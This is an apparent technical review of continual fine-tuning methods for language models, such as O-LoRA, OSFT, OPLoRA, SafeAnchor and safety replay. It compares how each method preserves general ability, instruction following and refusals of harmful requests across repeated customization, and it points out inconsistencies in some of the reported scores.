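New-task accuracy should appear beside forgetting in the main results, since a method can avoid forgetting by learning very little. Nayak and colleagues do this well in a figure that plots new-task accuracy against backward transfer on TRACE. They ran each method at several settings, including three replay buffer sizes and three values of O-LoRA's penalty weight, so each method appears as a curve. Readers can then see whether one method is better throughout or only makes a different trade-off between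 learning and forgetting.

These tests take little GPU time at the scale of the usual benchmarks. Using one GPU, Liu and colleagues trained O-LoRA with T5-large on the 15-task sequence in 13.3 minutes and evaluated it in 9.4 minutes. Nine runs, covering three task orders with three seeds each, would take about three and a half hours.

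## Keeping general knowledge and instruction following

An adapter that is orthogonal to all earlier adapters can still damage skills the model had before any customization. O-LoRA penalizes overlap only with previous adapters, and InfLoRA starts with an empty memory, so neither method constrains the first adapter to preserve those skills. General knowledge, reasoning and instruction following remain unprotected unless the developer builds a protected subspace for them.

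In the O-LoRA paper, Wang and colleagues argue that LoRA is less prone to forgetting pre-trained knowledge because it freezes the original weights. But while an adapter is active, the layer uses W + BA. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and a history question gives the layer the input (0, 1). An old adapter has the input row (1, 0) and the output column (1, 0), and a new one has the row (0, 1) and the column (0, −1). The adapters are orthogonal on both sides, so either version of the penalty is zero. Yet the new adapter changes the layer's output for the history question from (0, 1) to (0, 0).

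### O-LoRA's MMLU test

Wang and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and then on the four classification tasks in order 1. The scores are percentages:

| Model | MMLU | Average on the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.4 | – |
| After Alpaca | 37.5 | – |
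| After the four tasks, one reused adapter | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| After the four tasks, separate adapters without a penalty | 28.6 | 33.1 |
| After the four tasks, O-LoRA | 33.6 | 76.8 |

Guessing scores 25%, so O-LoRA kept 8.6 of the 12.5 points above chance, while separate adapters without the penalty kept 3.6. O-LoRA still ended slightly below the original LLaMA-7B, so the gain from Alpaca was gone. If the penalty treated the Alpaca adapter as an earlier task, it protected a subspace for part of the model's instruction tuning in this test. It did not protect a subspace for the knowledge in the original weights, although a penalty that shrinks new adapters would also limit damage to that knowledge.

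The collapse without O-LoRA doesn't seem to carry over to newer models. *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* repeats the test on Qwen3-8B, which scored 74.73 before training, 73.88 after training with one reused adapter, and 73.98 after training with O-LoRA. The 0.1-point difference between the two methods is negligible on a test of about 14,000 questions. The paper follows O-LoRA's released code, which it confirms penalizes the input matrices by summing absolute overlaps instead of squared ones.

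The same paper tests a stricter version called hard protection, which left MMLU at 74.59. Hard protection removes stored input directions from the new A before training, and again from every optimizer update to correct for Adam's rescaling. The stored directions come from earlier tasks, not from general text, so any benefit for MMLU depends on MMLU sharing input directions with those tasks.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

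Many multiple-choice evaluations compare the probabilities a model gives to the permitted options and count the most likely option as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Suppose a model just trained on a sentiment task gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, B 0.04, and A, C and D 0.02 each. If B is correct, the model gets full credit, but a user who asked the question would probably get the answer "positive".

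A steady score of this type is therefore evidence that the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones, but not that it can write a polite email, keep to a word limit or return valid JSON. If the model has to write its answer, a change of format can be mistaken for lost knowledge.

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* tests O-LoRA on sequences of 100 memorization tasks. After training on two of the paper's datasets, the model scored 45.8% and 52.0% on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, but averaged only 26.8% and 28.8% across general tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, some outputs repeated the training format instead of answering the question. General ability fell below 8% after training on random pairs of symbols.

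### TRACE's tests of general ability

In the TRACE paper, Wang and colleagues measure general ability separately from the eight trained tasks. Let G(t, i) be the score on general test i after round t, and M the number of tests. The General Ability Delta is the average change from the original model:

ΔG = (1/M) Σᵢ [G(t, i) − G(0, i)]

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after all eight rounds. The last column comes from Nayak and colleagues, who ran the same tests on their method, OSFT.

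| Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | One reused adapter | Replay | OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| GSM8K (math) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 34.2 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 23.5 | 33.2 | 21.7 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.5 | 77.9 | 53.4 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
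| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 77.6 |
| Average change | – | −2.6 | −7.0 | −2.3 | −0.6 |

Full fine-tuning cut the score on GSM8K, a math test, by 87%, but gains in other languages and reading comprehension offset most of that loss in the average. Without GSM8K, the average would have risen by 1.4 points. Full fine-tuning did no serious harm to scores on MMLU, BoolQ or PIQA, which TRACE scores by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Scores fell sharply on GSM8K and BBH, the two tests that require written reasoning.

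Part of the cause is probably the style of the training answers. TRACE's two arithmetic tasks have bare numbers as answers, so the model learns to skip the working that GSM8K requires. BBH scores rose after training on the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. When Wang and colleagues added reasoning written by GPT-4 to the training answers, the GSM8K score was 12.7 points higher than with ordinary full fine-tuning. They used only 500 examples per task, compared with 5,000 for full fine-tuning, so lighter training may explain some of the difference. Still, the wording of the training data can matter as much as the directions of the update.

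Larger models did not forget less. Under full fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B-Chat lost 13.3 points on average, and its MMLU score dropped from 54.6 to 41.9. This is a reason to doubt the O-LoRA paper's suggestion that larger models resist forgetting better, at least for general abilities.

### Instruction following after sequential training

TRACE also defines an Instruction Following Delta, but the paper reports comparisons instead of a single score. GPT-4 judges the trained model's answers against those of the original on 175 prompts from Self-Instruct and 300 from LIMA, two collections of everyday requests. Nayak and colleagues give the following results against Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent:

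| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14 | 34 | 53 |
| One reused adapter | 3 | 4 | 94 |
| Replay | 10 | 18 | 72 |
| OSFT | 24 | 56 | 20 |

OSFT's answers were about as good as the original model's. If the comparison used all 475 prompts, the standard error of its 4-point lead is about 3 points. The other three methods clearly made the answers worse, but the ranking of full fine-tuning and replay is uncertain because a table in the TRACE paper reverses it, with losses of 58% for full fine-tuning and 55% for replay. Replay also has the best scores on the trained tasks, so retaining those tasks well does not guarantee good answers to other requests.

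Neither of Nayak and colleagues' two comparisons includes O-LoRA. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) tests it during continual instruction tuning and reports that models trained with existing methods still lose general ability and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Its remedy is to keep function vectors (internal activations that represent a task) from shifting during training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes preserving instruction following as the practical goal of training on TRACE, but its overall accuracy measure covers only the eight trained tasks. There is therefore little evidence that orthogonality between adapters preserves instruction following.

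### OSFT: training in the weaker directions

OSFT, short for orthogonal subspace fine-tuning, protects directions in the weights themselves. It begins with a singular value decomposition of each weight matrix:

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is an output direction, and the singular value σᵢ is how strongly W connects them. OSFT freezes the k strongest terms and trains the rest. It repeats the decomposition before each task, so the frozen part can include what the model learned in earlier rounds. OSFT can train a large share of the model's parameters, so it is not a small adapter.

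To choose k, OSFT can measure how similar a layer's outputs are to its inputs, on the assumption that layers which mostly pass information along need more protection. The share of directions to freeze is

share = 0.1 + 0.7I

where I is the layer's similarity score, scaled to average 1 across layers. Nayak and colleagues describe 0.8 as an upper bound, but it is the share for an average layer, and any layer with I above 1 gets more. Computing I requires about 500 examples from the previous task, which a developer may not be allowed to keep.

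The alternative schedule needs no old data. For task i of n, it freezes the strongest (i − 1)/n of the directions. With eight tasks, it freezes 0% in the first round, 12.5% in the second and 87.5% in the last. On average, 56% of the directions remain trainable, the same figure Nayak and colleagues report for their main TRACE configuration. The published TRACE results therefore probably come from this schedule, which gives the original model no protection in the first round. A developer who wants to preserve general abilities should freeze some directions from the start.

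The paper describes the constraint in two ways that are not equivalent. The printed formula for the projected gradient is

G − UₖUₖᵀGVₖVₖᵀ

where G is the gradient for W, and the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the k strongest output and input directions. This removes only changes that connect a protected input to a protected output. For example, if the first coordinate is protected on both sides and G has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the result has the rows (0, 2) and (3, 4). The 3 still changes the output for the protected input (1, 0). The implementation is stricter. It keeps the trainable directions orthogonal to the frozen ones on both sides, so only the 4 would remain.

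Nayak and colleagues project the gradients before AdamW rescales them, so even this projection is not exact. Projecting the update that the optimizer applies to the weights, as hard protection does, would make it exact.

The projection helps the model retain trained tasks. On the short classification sequence, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy was 79.6% with the projection and 31.2% without it. Accuracy also depends on how much is frozen, which is set by two constants. Raising them from 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.9 lowered accuracy to 71.1%, and halving the original values lowered it to 51.5%.

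The results for general ability are mixed. OSFT has the best average in the TRACE table, but it scores only 7.7 on GSM8K, compared with 26.1 for the original model and 14.7 for the reused adapter. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge the loss and suggest adding worked reasoning to the training data.

They also tested how well Mistral-7B retains instruction following after one further round of training. Its instruction-following score was 19.0 before this round, 18.6 after training on GSM8K, 17.8 after another math dataset and 18.3 after reasoning tasks. After a mixture of math, science questions and database queries, it fell to 14.7, below the 15.9 of a competing method that updates only selected weights. Training on a single narrow task is therefore an easier test of retention than training on the varied data a real customer might supply.

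Decomposing all the matrices of Llama-2-7B takes about two minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with 25 minutes to train on 7,000 examples for three epochs. Memory can be a bigger constraint. For an n × n matrix with r trainable directions, Nayak and colleagues estimate that OSFT stores 2n² + 6nr numbers during training, against 4n² for full fine-tuning, so it saves memory only when r is below n/3. With 56% of the directions trainable, it would need about a third more memory than full fine-tuning.

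### OPLoRA: projecting an adapter on both sides

Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, apply a similar idea to an ordinary low-rank adapter. They compute the k strongest singular directions of W once, before training, and restrict the update to

ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ)BA(I − VₖVₖᵀ)

The right-hand projection removes the protected input directions, so ΔWvᵢ = 0 for each of them. The left-hand projection stops the adapter from writing to the protected output directions. Together they ensure that

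(W + ΔW)vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ and (W + ΔW)ᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ

for every protected i. The k strongest connections keep their directions and strengths exactly, whatever A and B learn.

Suppose W has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and k = 1. An adapter with the input row (1, 1) and the output column (1, 2) normally adds the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) to W. After both projections, it adds (0, 0) and (0, 2). The output for the input (1, 0) stays at (10, 0), but the output for (0.6, 0.8) changes from (6, 0.8) to (6, 2.4). The guarantee covers the protected directions, and most real inputs also have parts outside them.

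Xiong and Xie fine-tuned two models on commonsense questions, math or code, then tested each on three datasets from other areas. The table shows the average of those three scores:

| Model and training data | LoRA | OPLoRA, k = 16 | OPLoRA, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, commonsense | 30.8 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, math | 49.6 | 51.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 56.1 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
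| Qwen2.5-7B, commonsense | 49.5 | 50.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 61.0 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 60.3 | 60.5 | 60.7 |

With k = 128, OPLoRA beats LoRA in all six cases, but five of the gains are below one point. The sixth is a 2-point gain after math training, and most of it comes from one set of easy science questions. In the first row, all three individual scores for k = 16 are identical to LoRA's, which may be a copying error. The tables leave out scores for the untuned models, so readers can't tell how much forgetting either method caused. Each test involves one round of fine-tuning, and none measures instruction following.

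OPLoRA takes moderately longer to train than LoRA. On the commonsense data, it took 6 hours 12 minutes, plus 5.5 minutes for the decomposition, compared with 5 hours 13 minutes for LoRA. The method could also extend to a sequence of tasks, because the sum of the adapters leaves the original k connections intact if every adapter uses the same two projections. The adapters could still interfere with one another, so a developer would also need O-LoRA's penalty or another method to prevent that.

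### Do large singular values mark important knowledge?

Both methods assume that the strongest directions of W matter most for what the model knows. Nayak and colleagues tested this on Granite 8B, a language model from IBM. In one matrix near the end of the network, they measured the average size of an earlier task's inputs along each direction vᵢ. It was 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8 for the three strongest directions and kept falling after that. Removing 99% of the matrix's directions did not lower the model's average score on six general tests.

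This supports the assumption for that matrix, but small components can add up. If 4,000 weak directions each had a size of 0.9, their combined size would be about 57, as large as the strongest direction alone. The results were less favorable for the attention key matrices, where removing just the weakest 10% of directions lowered the average score in 9 of 12 cases. The tests also removed weak directions, whereas fine-tuning can strengthen them. For example, suppose W has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), so that it ignores the second coordinate of its input. For the input (1, 5), the output is (10, 0). An update allowed by OPLoRA could set W's last entry to 1, which changes the output to (10, 5). Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails if earlier tasks' inputs extend into the weak directions.

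Another reason for caution is that starting adapters in the weakest directions, as MiLoRA does, didn't protect coding in Xiong and Xie's comparison. After commonsense training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.6% on a Python test with MiLoRA and 58.6% with ordinary LoRA. MiLoRA doesn't force the adapter to stay in those directions, and such a sudden collapse may come from a change in output format.

A developer can instead limit how much the adapters change each layer's response to general questions, much as InfLoRA does for earlier tasks. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) introduces LoRA-Null, which collects layer inputs from 256 trivia questions and builds adapters that barely respond to them. The paper proves that a version of the method leaves each layer's output on those inputs approximately unchanged. *SC-LoRA* (2025) also uses 256 trivia questions to choose its starting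 subspace, and reports better math scores than full fine-tuning with relatively well-preserved world knowledge.

Both papers draw their samples from NQ Open, which is also one of their three knowledge tests, so the other two tests are more informative. The choice of samples also limits what the method protects. In Xiong and Xie's tests, LoRA-Null scored only 19.8% on the same Python test, perhaps because trivia questions produce different inputs than code does. A better sample would include ordinary instructions, code, math and several languages.

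*Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a method for developers who do not have the pre-training data, which estimates the gradients that data would have produced and keeps new updates orthogonal to them. This is closer to orthogonal gradient descent and directly protects the original model's abilities, but how well it does so depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

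### A check after each customization

None of these methods guarantees that a model will still behave well on ordinary requests, so a developer should test it after every round. The test set should stay fixed and separate from the data used for training or for building protected subspaces. A practical version has four parts:

1. Give the model about 200 varied instructions unrelated to the new task, such as writing an email or explaining a concept. Ask a judge to compare its answers with the original model's, showing each pair in both orders, and read a sample of the losses.
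2. Give it 100 to 300 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as valid JSON with three named fields, exactly four bullet points or fewer than 50 words.
3. Ask general knowledge questions across many subjects. Score them once by the probabilities of the options and once by the answers the model writes.
4. Include math problems that require several steps, and code that the developer can run. Report these scores separately.

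Each result needs a comparison with both the previous version and the original model, because a loss of one point per round, which may look harmless, adds up to ten points after ten rounds.

Using the same prompts each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that, of 300 format checks, the new model fails 20 that the old one passed and passes 5 that the old one failed. The net drop is 15 checks, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

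If knowledge scores hold steady when measured by option probabilities but fall on written answers, the model has probably learned the new task's format, and a clearer prompt or more varied training answers may help. If both scores fall, the developer should try a lower learning rate, mix general instructions into training or protect a broader sample of inputs. If none of this works, the developer can still subtract the latest adapter.

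## Keeping safety behavior through repeated customization

Each round of customizing a chat model can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. They used 5,000 examples and three epochs per domain, with rank-16 adapters on four attention matrices.

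Their safety score is the average of three percentages: the share of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses (from the HarmBench benchmark), its truthfulness on questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 100 minus a measure of social bias (BBQ). The domain score combines medical, legal and coding tests. After all three rounds, the averages over five seeds were:

| Method | Safety | Domain tasks | MMLU |
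|---|---|---|---|
| Before customization | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 45.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

Safe LoRA projects each finished adapter toward the weight changes that alignment training made. SafeGrad removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient.

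Plain LoRA lowered the safety score by 47.8 points but the MMLU score by only 1.3, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the damage. O-LoRA prevented 5.1 points of the safety loss. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with plain LoRA and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor. Guo and colleagues did not test O-LoRA on that model.

### Why O-LoRA protects so little here

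O-LoRA penalizes overlap between a new adapter and earlier ones, but no earlier adapter represents safety. The refusals come from alignment training, which changed the base weights W, and O-LoRA does not protect those weights. The medical adapter is trained first, so it has no penalty, and the law adapter is penalized only for overlap with the medical one. The law adapter can therefore be orthogonal to the medical adapter and still turn a refusal into an answer.

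Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, nevertheless found a much larger benefit from O-LoRA. They trained three newer models on general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered, averaged over the four rounds:

| Model | Plain LoRA | O-LoRA | Random fifth of the data | Selected fifth of the data |
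|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 16.5 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 23.3 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

O-LoRA cut the average rate of harmful answers by about half on all three models, but the rate varied widely between rounds. On Qwen2.5-7B, O-LoRA's standard deviation was 19.7 points, about what one round at 46% and three rounds at 7% would produce. A company that releases the model after every round needs to know the worst result as well as the average.

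Bach and colleagues trained for one epoch per task instead of three, at half the learning rate, so their models may have drifted less to begin with. Neither study includes a run with new adapters and λ₁ = 0, so freezing the old adapters may explain some of the benefit. O-LoRA also forgot more of the trained tasks than plain LoRA did on Qwen2.5-7B (backward transfer of −8.8 versus −1.7), so a method that preserves refusals well can still lose skills.

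The last column shows Bach and colleagues' own method, which needs no safety data. It discards examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. The examples with the largest gradients often require a very short answer where the aligned model would write a long one. Training on a random 20% also helped, so part of the improvement comes from training less. Selecting the examples adds 51% to the computation.

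### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor looks for the adapter directions that refusals depend on and keeps new training out of them:

1. Collect 500 calibration examples: harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests with helpful answers.
2. For each example, compute the gradient g of the response's log-probability with respect to all entries of an adapter's A and B. Average the matrices ggᵀ over the examples to get F, the empirical Fisher information.
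3. Keep the strongest eigenvectors of F, enough to cover 90% of its total. These are the directions in which a small change affects the calibration responses most.
4. While training on a domain, remove most or all of the part of each task gradient that lies in these directions.
5. After the round, test the model on 200 harmful requests. If its refusal rate is more than 5% below the original rate, train for 200 further steps on a mixture of calibration and domain examples.
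6. Recompute the protected directions, merge them with the old ones and start the next domain.

Step 4 is stricter where F is larger. The gradient keeps a share α of its protected part:

α = max(0, 1 − λ · tr(F))

Here tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues, and λ is 0.5. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0). If tr(F) = 1.6, then α = 0.2 and the gradient becomes (0.6, 4). If tr(F) is 2 or more, the gradient becomes (0, 4). An anchor loss also penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on the calibration examples, so safety data influences every training step.

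Guo and colleagues added the components one at a time:

| Configuration | Safety | Domain tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Find the subspace but don't use it | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| Strict projection (α = 0) | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Adaptive projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Adaptive projection and anchor loss | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full SafeAnchor, with monitoring and repair | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full SafeAnchor, but never updating the subspace | 80.1 | 61.0 |

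Most of the safety benefit comes from projection. It protects about eight directions in an adapter with 131,072 entries, yet removing them from the task gradients lowers scores on the domain tasks by about four points. The new domains must therefore use some of the same directions as the calibration responses. Adaptive projection loosens this protection, and it is harder to explain why that raised safety by 2.8 points. Monitoring triggered a repair in only 3 of 15 rounds.

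The method's protection is also incomplete at the start of training. A new adapter normally begins with B = 0, which makes the gradient for A zero, so the first protected subspace contains only directions in B. If each domain's adapter also starts with a different random A, the directions stored from an earlier adapter no longer describe the same changes to the model. Guo and colleagues report average cosines of 0.87 to 0.91 between the protected directions before and after each round, which suggests that they kept or reused the same A. Developers who start each adapter afresh should recompute the directions before training as well as afterwards.

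Guo and colleagues also extended the sequence to finance and science. These are the safety scores after each round:

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

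With plain LoRA, the loss per round grew over the first three rounds, from 13.1 to 16.8 to 17.9 points. SafeAnchor lost about two points per round, with no sign of leveling off, and after five rounds it had kept 89% of the original score. The order of the first three domains made little difference. Across all six orders, SafeAnchor ended between 83.9 and 85.2 and plain LoRA between 40.5 and 44.9.

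### Problems with the reported scores

The starting score of 91.4 looks too high. The three parts of the safety score must add up to 274.2, so even if the model refused every harmful request and showed no bias, its TruthfulQA score would have to be at least 74.2. Bach and colleagues' customized models, all newer than Llama 2, scored 38 to 50 on TruthfulQA. This comparison does not prove an error, because those models had already gone through further training and there are several ways to score the benchmark. Separate scores for the three parts would settle the matter, but Guo and colleagues do not report them.

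The size of the decline is also surprising. After five rounds with plain LoRA, the three parts add up to 74.7, down 199.5 points from the start. The refusal rate can account for at most 100 of those points, so truthfulness and the bias score must have lost at least 99.5 points between them. That is a large drop for a model whose MMLU score had hardly changed after three rounds.

The monitoring results do not fit the final scores either. The method section describes the monitored score as a refusal rate, but Guo and colleagues calculate the repair threshold from the combined safety score (0.95 × 91.4 = 86.83). They report that every repair brought the model back above this threshold. If the monitored score is the combined one, every run must have ended above 86.83, yet the final average is 85.2. If it is the refusal rate, they used the wrong baseline, unless that rate also started at 91.4%.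 In that case TruthfulQA would have to be at least 82.8.

These problems make the exact scores unreliable, though SafeAnchor's lead is large enough that the ranking could stay the same after a correction. The code is public, so other researchers can check the results. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites the study, but there seems to be no independent replication yet.

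Ordinary customization does not always weaken refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on harmless data and 95% afterwards. It refused 99% when fine-tuned with SaLoRA, which preserves the model's activations on safety prompts. A developer should therefore check whether plain LoRA weakens refusals before adding a more complicated method.

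### Safety as the first adapter

O-LoRA would have something to protect if safety had its own adapter. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained such adapters on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, without any general data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered on one of their three safety tests, SaladBench, and the MMLU score:

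| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 1.2 | 70.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.6 | 0.2 | 54.5 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.1 | 1.1 | 56.8 | 53.4 |

Full fine-tuning on the same data also nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it cut Llama's MMLU score to 9.3, and fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. Mou and colleagues also added safety training in three successive rounds, each covering new kinds of harmful request. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 24.6% to 10.7%, then 3.0%, then 0.4%, while its MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original.

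Mou and colleagues attribute the small loss of ability to the low overlap between the adapters' main input directions and the strongest input directions of W. The cosines between them were below about 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 after full fine-tuning. Much of this separation may come from the random starting values of A. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the 64 cosines between eight random directions and eight fixed ones is typically about 0.04. Adapters for code and finance overlapped more with W, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

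To use this with O-LoRA, a developer would train the safety adapter first, freeze it and include it in the penalty for every later domain. Adapters with orthogonal input directions can still write to the same output direction, so a later adapter could cancel the safety adapter's effect. Constraining the output directions instead would prevent this, so it seems better for safety.

The safety adapter contains only the refusal training the developer added. Refusals the model already had remain in W, unprotected. Mou and colleagues trained no medical or legal adapters on top of their safety adapters, so their results do not show whether the refusals would last through such training.

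### Replaying safety examples

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated alignment as the first task and customization as the second. They took base models without safety training, aligned them on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned them on math problems, film review sentiment or code. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered and its score on the new task:

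| Method | Math | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

The damage from plain LoRA depended heavily on the task, with more than ten times as many harmful answers after math as after sentiment.

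Alssum and colleagues judge DER the best method overall. It stores safety prompts along with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token. During customization, it penalizes the squared difference between the current logits z(x) and the stored ones z_safe(x):

Loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z_safe(x)‖²

The stored logits include the aligned model's scores for every token in the vocabulary at each position, not just the text of its refusal. They take up more space than text. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so at two bytes per number, the logits for 250 refusals of 100 tokens each would take up 1.6 gigabytes.

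On harmless data, however, A-GEM did about as well as DER on safety and slightly better on all three tasks. A-GEM also stores safety examples, but it uses them to project gradients. If the task gradient has a negative dot product with the safety gradient, so that a step would increase the safety loss, A-GEM removes the conflicting part. For a safety gradient of (0, 1), it changes a task gradient of (2, −1) to (2, 0) and leaves (2, 1) unchanged. SafeAnchor's strict projection would change both to (2, 0) if (0, 1) were its protected direction. DER did better overall because it was more reliable when the training data contained harmful examples.

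DER also made the models more cautious. In runs where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the DER models refused 9–16% of harmless requests that sounded risky. The rate was 1–3% for LwF, which keeps the model's internal representations of the new data close to those of the aligned model and stores no safety examples.

Alssum and colleagues did not test O-LoRA, InfLoRA or any other orthogonal adapter. They also customized each model only once, so their results do not show whether replay would prevent gradual decline over several rounds. Guo and colleagues found that simply mixing in safety examples did not prevent it. One likely reason the results differ is that Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from the dataset they had used for alignment. Companies that customize someone else's chat model rarely have the original alignment data.

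The wording of the replayed refusals may matter too. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety through continued fine-tuning. It attributes this to stock refusals, which teach the model one narrow kind of response to very different requests, a behavior that is easy to learn but also easy to lose. Its method, NEST, instead trains the model on refusals that address the particular request in language natural for the model.

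### Adding safety without losing skills

Conversely, safety training can damage a model's general abilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called OGPSA. It computes one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful ones, then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in the span of those two gradients, much as orthogonal gradient descent does to protect old tasks.

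The reference gradients change as the model does, so OGPSA recomputes them every 5 to 30 steps, using about 200 examples per reference. When it never recomputed them, resistance to harmful requests fell from 72.6 to 65.1 in one test, and the score on factual questions fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B after two stages of safety training, first on safe responses and then on pairs of better and worse ones:

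| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | General data mixed in | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| AdvGLUE (robustness to altered text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |

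The best evidence for OGPSA is that it kept instruction following almost intact, whereas ordinary safety training lowered it by 12 points. OGPSA did not preserve MMLU performance.

Sun and colleagues' headline measure, the average percentage change on ten tests, is less informative. OGPSA raises it from 34.0% to 42.7%, but SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of these 8.8 points, because the original score was so low that a difference of 2.5 correct answers per hundred counts as a 75% change. SimpleQA also accounts for OGPSA's entire lead over gradient projection memory, the method that stores input directions, on the same model.

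In one training run, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training and 4 hours 5 minutes for safety training with general data mixed in. OGPSA updates the whole model, but a developer could apply the same projection while training a safety adapter.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on a safety subspace face a basic limit. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest output directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned aligned models on math problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update within that subspace.

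The subspace's directions strengthened the learning of both math and harmful behavior more than random directions did, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have affected harmful behavior much more than math. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture and removed these directions from the update, math ability and harmful behavior declined together. Updates from harmful answers also overlapped more with updates from math than with those from alignment. The paper's earlier title, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, was broader than the current one, which limits the claim to linear subspaces.

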